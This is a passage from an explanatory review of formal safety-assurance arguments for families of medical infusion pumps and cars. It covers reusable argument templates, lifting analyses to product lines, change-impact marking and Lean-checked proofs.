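Even if the formula is right, a proof about the model doesn't show that the device behaves like the model. In *PLACIDUS*, the 2024 forerunner of this work, the alarm claim was about the system itself, so the argument included a fourth subclaim that the model represents the system. The researchers left that subclaim unsupported. In the 2025 version, the claim is about the model, so the step is valid without the fourth subclaim, but someone still has to show elsewhere in the safety case that the model represents the device.

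In the keynote talk *Assuring Product Lines of Complex Systems*, Chechik (2025) used the same kind of argument for a driver-assistance system that should hand control back to the driver whenever it raises an alarm. Chechik marked the subclaim that the model includes all the relevant alarms as needing further support. The argument also assumes that the driver is present, conscious and able-bodied.

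In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby describe much of assurance as relating models to one another and ultimately to the actual system. They quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who wrote that whether a formal specification does something useful is "an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument".

### Templates proved in advance

The 2021 tool looked for a new proof whenever an engineer entered a new set of claims, and a failed search could mean either a bad argument or a missing lemma. The newer method avoids the search by relying on templates that someone has already proved valid. A template now has three parts:

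- the kind of claim that it supports;
- a rule that turns the engineer's input into subclaims;
- a correctness condition on the input.

The alarm template takes a model and a formula as input, and the condition is that this model is the same as the one in the claim. Software can check this by comparing the two models.

The drawback is that each template fits only one kind of claim. The alarm template, for example, cannot show that a pump never gives a double dose. That claim would need another template with its own proof. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a similar approach, in which engineers assemble most of an argument from reusable parts, ideally ones that are already certified.

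Templates can also help to write the argument. One template from Murphy and colleagues runs a query, an automatic search of the model for every state of a certain kind, such as alarm states. Its subclaims are that the query describes alarm states correctly, that the search engine returns everything that matches, and that the system responds safely to every alarm in the results. A simple form of domain decomposition then splits the last subclaim into one per alarm.

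This template gets its list of alarms by querying the model, so an engineer cannot leave out the flat-battery alarm by mistake. However, the query will miss any alarm that is not in the model.

### One argument for many products

A family with n optional features can contain up to 2ⁿ products, so writing a separate argument for each soon becomes impractical. Chechik expects the problem to grow in cars as manufacturers send more software updates wirelessly. Some owners will skip updates and others will have poor connections, so more combinations of software will be on the road at once.

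Engineers can describe a whole family of products in one model by labelling each part with the features it needs. To get the model of one product, they choose a set of features, called a configuration, and delete every part whose label does not fit it. Murphy and colleagues label the parts of the safety argument in the same way.

Take an invented family of pumps with two optional features: RATE, which checks the flow rate, and DRUG, which checks the drug type. The claim is that the pump responds safely to every alarm, and it has three subclaims:

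| Subclaim | Pumps it applies to |
|---|---|
| The pump responds safely to a battery alarm | All |
| The pump responds safely to a flow-rate alarm | Those with RATE |
| The pump responds safely to a wrong-drug alarm | Those with DRUG |

The two features allow four configurations: neither feature, RATE alone, DRUG alone, and both. An engineer gets the argument for a pump with RATE alone by deleting the third subclaim. An ordinary query on the model of that pump would find the battery and flow-rate alarms, giving the same two subclaims.

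Lifting means redefining an analysis or template so that it handles the whole family at once, and it is correct only if these two routes always agree. If f is the ordinary analysis, f↑ the lifted one, x the family's model and c a configuration, the requirement is

f↑(x)|c = f(x|c),

where "|c" means "keep only what belongs to configuration c". On the left, the engineer analyses the family and then extracts the result for one product. On the right, the engineer extracts the product's model and then analyses it.

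Suppose a faulty lifted query labels the battery alarm as belonging only to pumps with RATE. The extracted argument for the basic pump would then have no battery subclaim, even though the pump has a battery alarm. So when an engineer uses a lifted analysis, the template adds a subclaim that the lifting is correct. This subclaim needs support only once for each analysis, because it does not depend on the family.

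The battery subclaim appears in all four arguments, but it is about a different model in each. DRUG might add a step that restarts the motor during a battery alarm, so evidence from the basic pump would not be enough. A lifted model checker checks all four models in one analysis.

*PLACIDUS* notes that some of these checkers report only one counterexample for the whole family. A result with no violations still covers every product, but a counterexample shows only that at least one product fails, so engineers then have to find out which others do.

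If a template is valid for single products and is lifted correctly, it is also valid for families, as long as its correctness condition holds in every configuration. This is because correct lifting ensures that the subclaims extracted for any configuration are the ones the ordinary template would have produced. Since the ordinary template is valid, those subclaims entail the claim.

This saves a lot of work, because the experts who proved the original template valid do not have to start again for the family, and safety engineers can argue much as they would for a single product.

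### Twenty pumps and one property

Murphy and colleagues tried the method on an existing infusion pump model from a multi-institute research project. They linked five optional features to the states and steps that each one needs, which gave 20 valid configurations. Without restrictions, five features would allow 32 combinations. The model's rule that a pump for several drugs must also check the drug type and have a display would reduce them to 20.

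The top claim is that the pump does not give a dose immediately after an alarm. The researchers ran a lifted query to find the alarm states. The tool then created a subclaim for each state and labelled each subclaim with the features it needs. The researchers showed in detail how to support one subclaim, about the alarm for a dose rate beyond the hard limits. This subclaim applies only to pumps that check the infusion rate.

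For this subclaim they gave the lifted model checker a formula with this structure:

AG [dose-rate alarm] AX (¬ normal infusion)

The formula means that whenever the pump raises a dose-rate alarm, none of the possible next states is normal infusion. The checker found no violation, so the formula is true of the model of every pump in the family that checks the infusion rate.

The researchers had not yet produced evidence that the formula expresses the claim. The formula covers only what happens immediately after the alarm, so a pump that started infusing again a few steps later, without anyone clearing the alarm, could still satisfy it. The formula also refers to only one infusing state, so an expert would have to check that the model has no other state in which the patient receives the drug.

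Murphy and colleagues call their argument partial and relatively narrow, and say they designed it to demonstrate the method. It shows that one argument can cover 20 configurations, but not that any pump is safe or that engineers would make fewer mistakes using the method. The researchers would like to evaluate the method with safety engineers from industry, whose procedures may be harder to formalize.

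### Adding a programmable infusion

The researchers also tested what happens when the family changes. They added a feature that lets users set the infusion rate and the total volume. If a user enters an unsafe rate, the pump raises a new alarm. The feature is available only on pumps that check the infusion rate and have a display. They also changed the display so that patients and doctors can look through past infusions.

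The tool gives each part of the argument one of three marks. "Reuse" means that it still holds, "revise" means that it needs new work, and "recheck" means that the tool cannot tell. A part can have different marks for different pumps. The top claim came out like this:

| Pumps | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No display | Reuse | Their model is unchanged |
| Display, but not programmable | Recheck | The new display functions changed the model, so the old model-checking result may no longer apply |
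| Programmable | Revise | The argument has no subclaim about the new alarm, and these pumps have never had an argument |

To get these marks, the tool first worked down from the top claim. It reran the query, found the new alarm, and marked the step that lists the alarms as "revise" for programmable pumps. It did not automatically rerun the model checker, because comparing the old and new models takes less work and can sometimes show that an earlier result still holds. No such comparison was available for this checker, so the tool marked the result as "recheck" for the older pumps with a display. It then worked back up, giving each claim the worst mark among its subclaims and the step that connects them.

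Under the combination rule above, 8 of the original 20 configurations have no display and 12 do. The tool therefore cleared only the 8 that the change did not affect, which saved little work. It was more useful for the other pumps, because it identified the next steps for engineers, which were to rerun the model checker and write a subclaim for the new alarm. Murphy and colleagues count 25 configurations after the change, but the rule they print allows 13, or 26 if hardware monitoring is optional.

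The marks for expert opinion require more caution. If an update added a second infusing state, the old dose-rate formula would not mention that state, and an expert's approval of the formula would be out of date. The tool would still let engineers reuse the approval, because the method assumes that evidence remains good if its claim does not refer to the model.

The query raises a similar problem. The researchers report no loss of support for the subclaim that the query describes every alarm state, but an expert could have checked the query only against the old model. If the query does not match a new alarm, the tool will not find that alarm, and no one will notice that the argument lacks a subclaim for it.

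### Which proofs Lean checked

The Lean proofs are about the method rather than the pumps. For *PLACIDUS*, the group defined safety arguments, templates and product families in Lean, then proved general results about lifting templates. An engineer who trusts these proofs does not have to work through the theory by hand. The code is available online.

A mistake in the *PLACIDUS* text shows why this is useful. The text gives the condition for domain decomposition backwards, requiring the parts to lie inside the original set when they should cover it. Under that condition, an engineer could list only one of three hazards and the step would still count as valid. Lean could not have accepted a proof of validity from the backwards condition, so the mistake is presumably only in the text. Murphy and colleagues stated the condition correctly in 2025.

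The Lean version also defines evidence more strictly, as a proof of the claim, so an expert's opinion or a test result does not count. The 2025 theory allows any evidence that someone can judge adequate. This is closer to how engineers work, but it means that the judgement is made outside the proof.

The 2025 paper's new results on how a change affects an argument have written proofs in an appendix, with no mention of a Lean version. The tool also uses special procedures for individual templates rather than following the general procedure exactly, so even a perfect proof of the general procedure would not guarantee that the marks in the pump case are correct.

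The pump tool does not call Lean when an engineer uses a template. It relies on templates that people have already verified, and Murphy and colleagues list a connection to a theorem prover as future work. The vending-machine tool, by contrast, produced a Lean script for each argument. The pump tool needs fewer proofs, but engineers have to trust that its code matches the templates in the theory.

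Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik had used Lean differently in 2021. They took an existing algorithm that marks the parts of a safety case as "reuse", "recheck" or "revise" after a change, and lifted it to product families. They proved in Lean that the lifted algorithm gives each product the same marks as the original would.

That proof does not show that the safety case is good. As Murphy and colleagues point out, the 2021 algorithm treats a safety case as a set of labelled parts, without using the argument's structure or the meaning of its claims. It would therefore process a bad argument as correctly as a good one. The original algorithm can also flag parts that are still fine, and a correctly lifted version will do the same. The 2025 method uses the argument's structure and meaning to give more precise marks, but its proofs have not been machine-checked in the same way.
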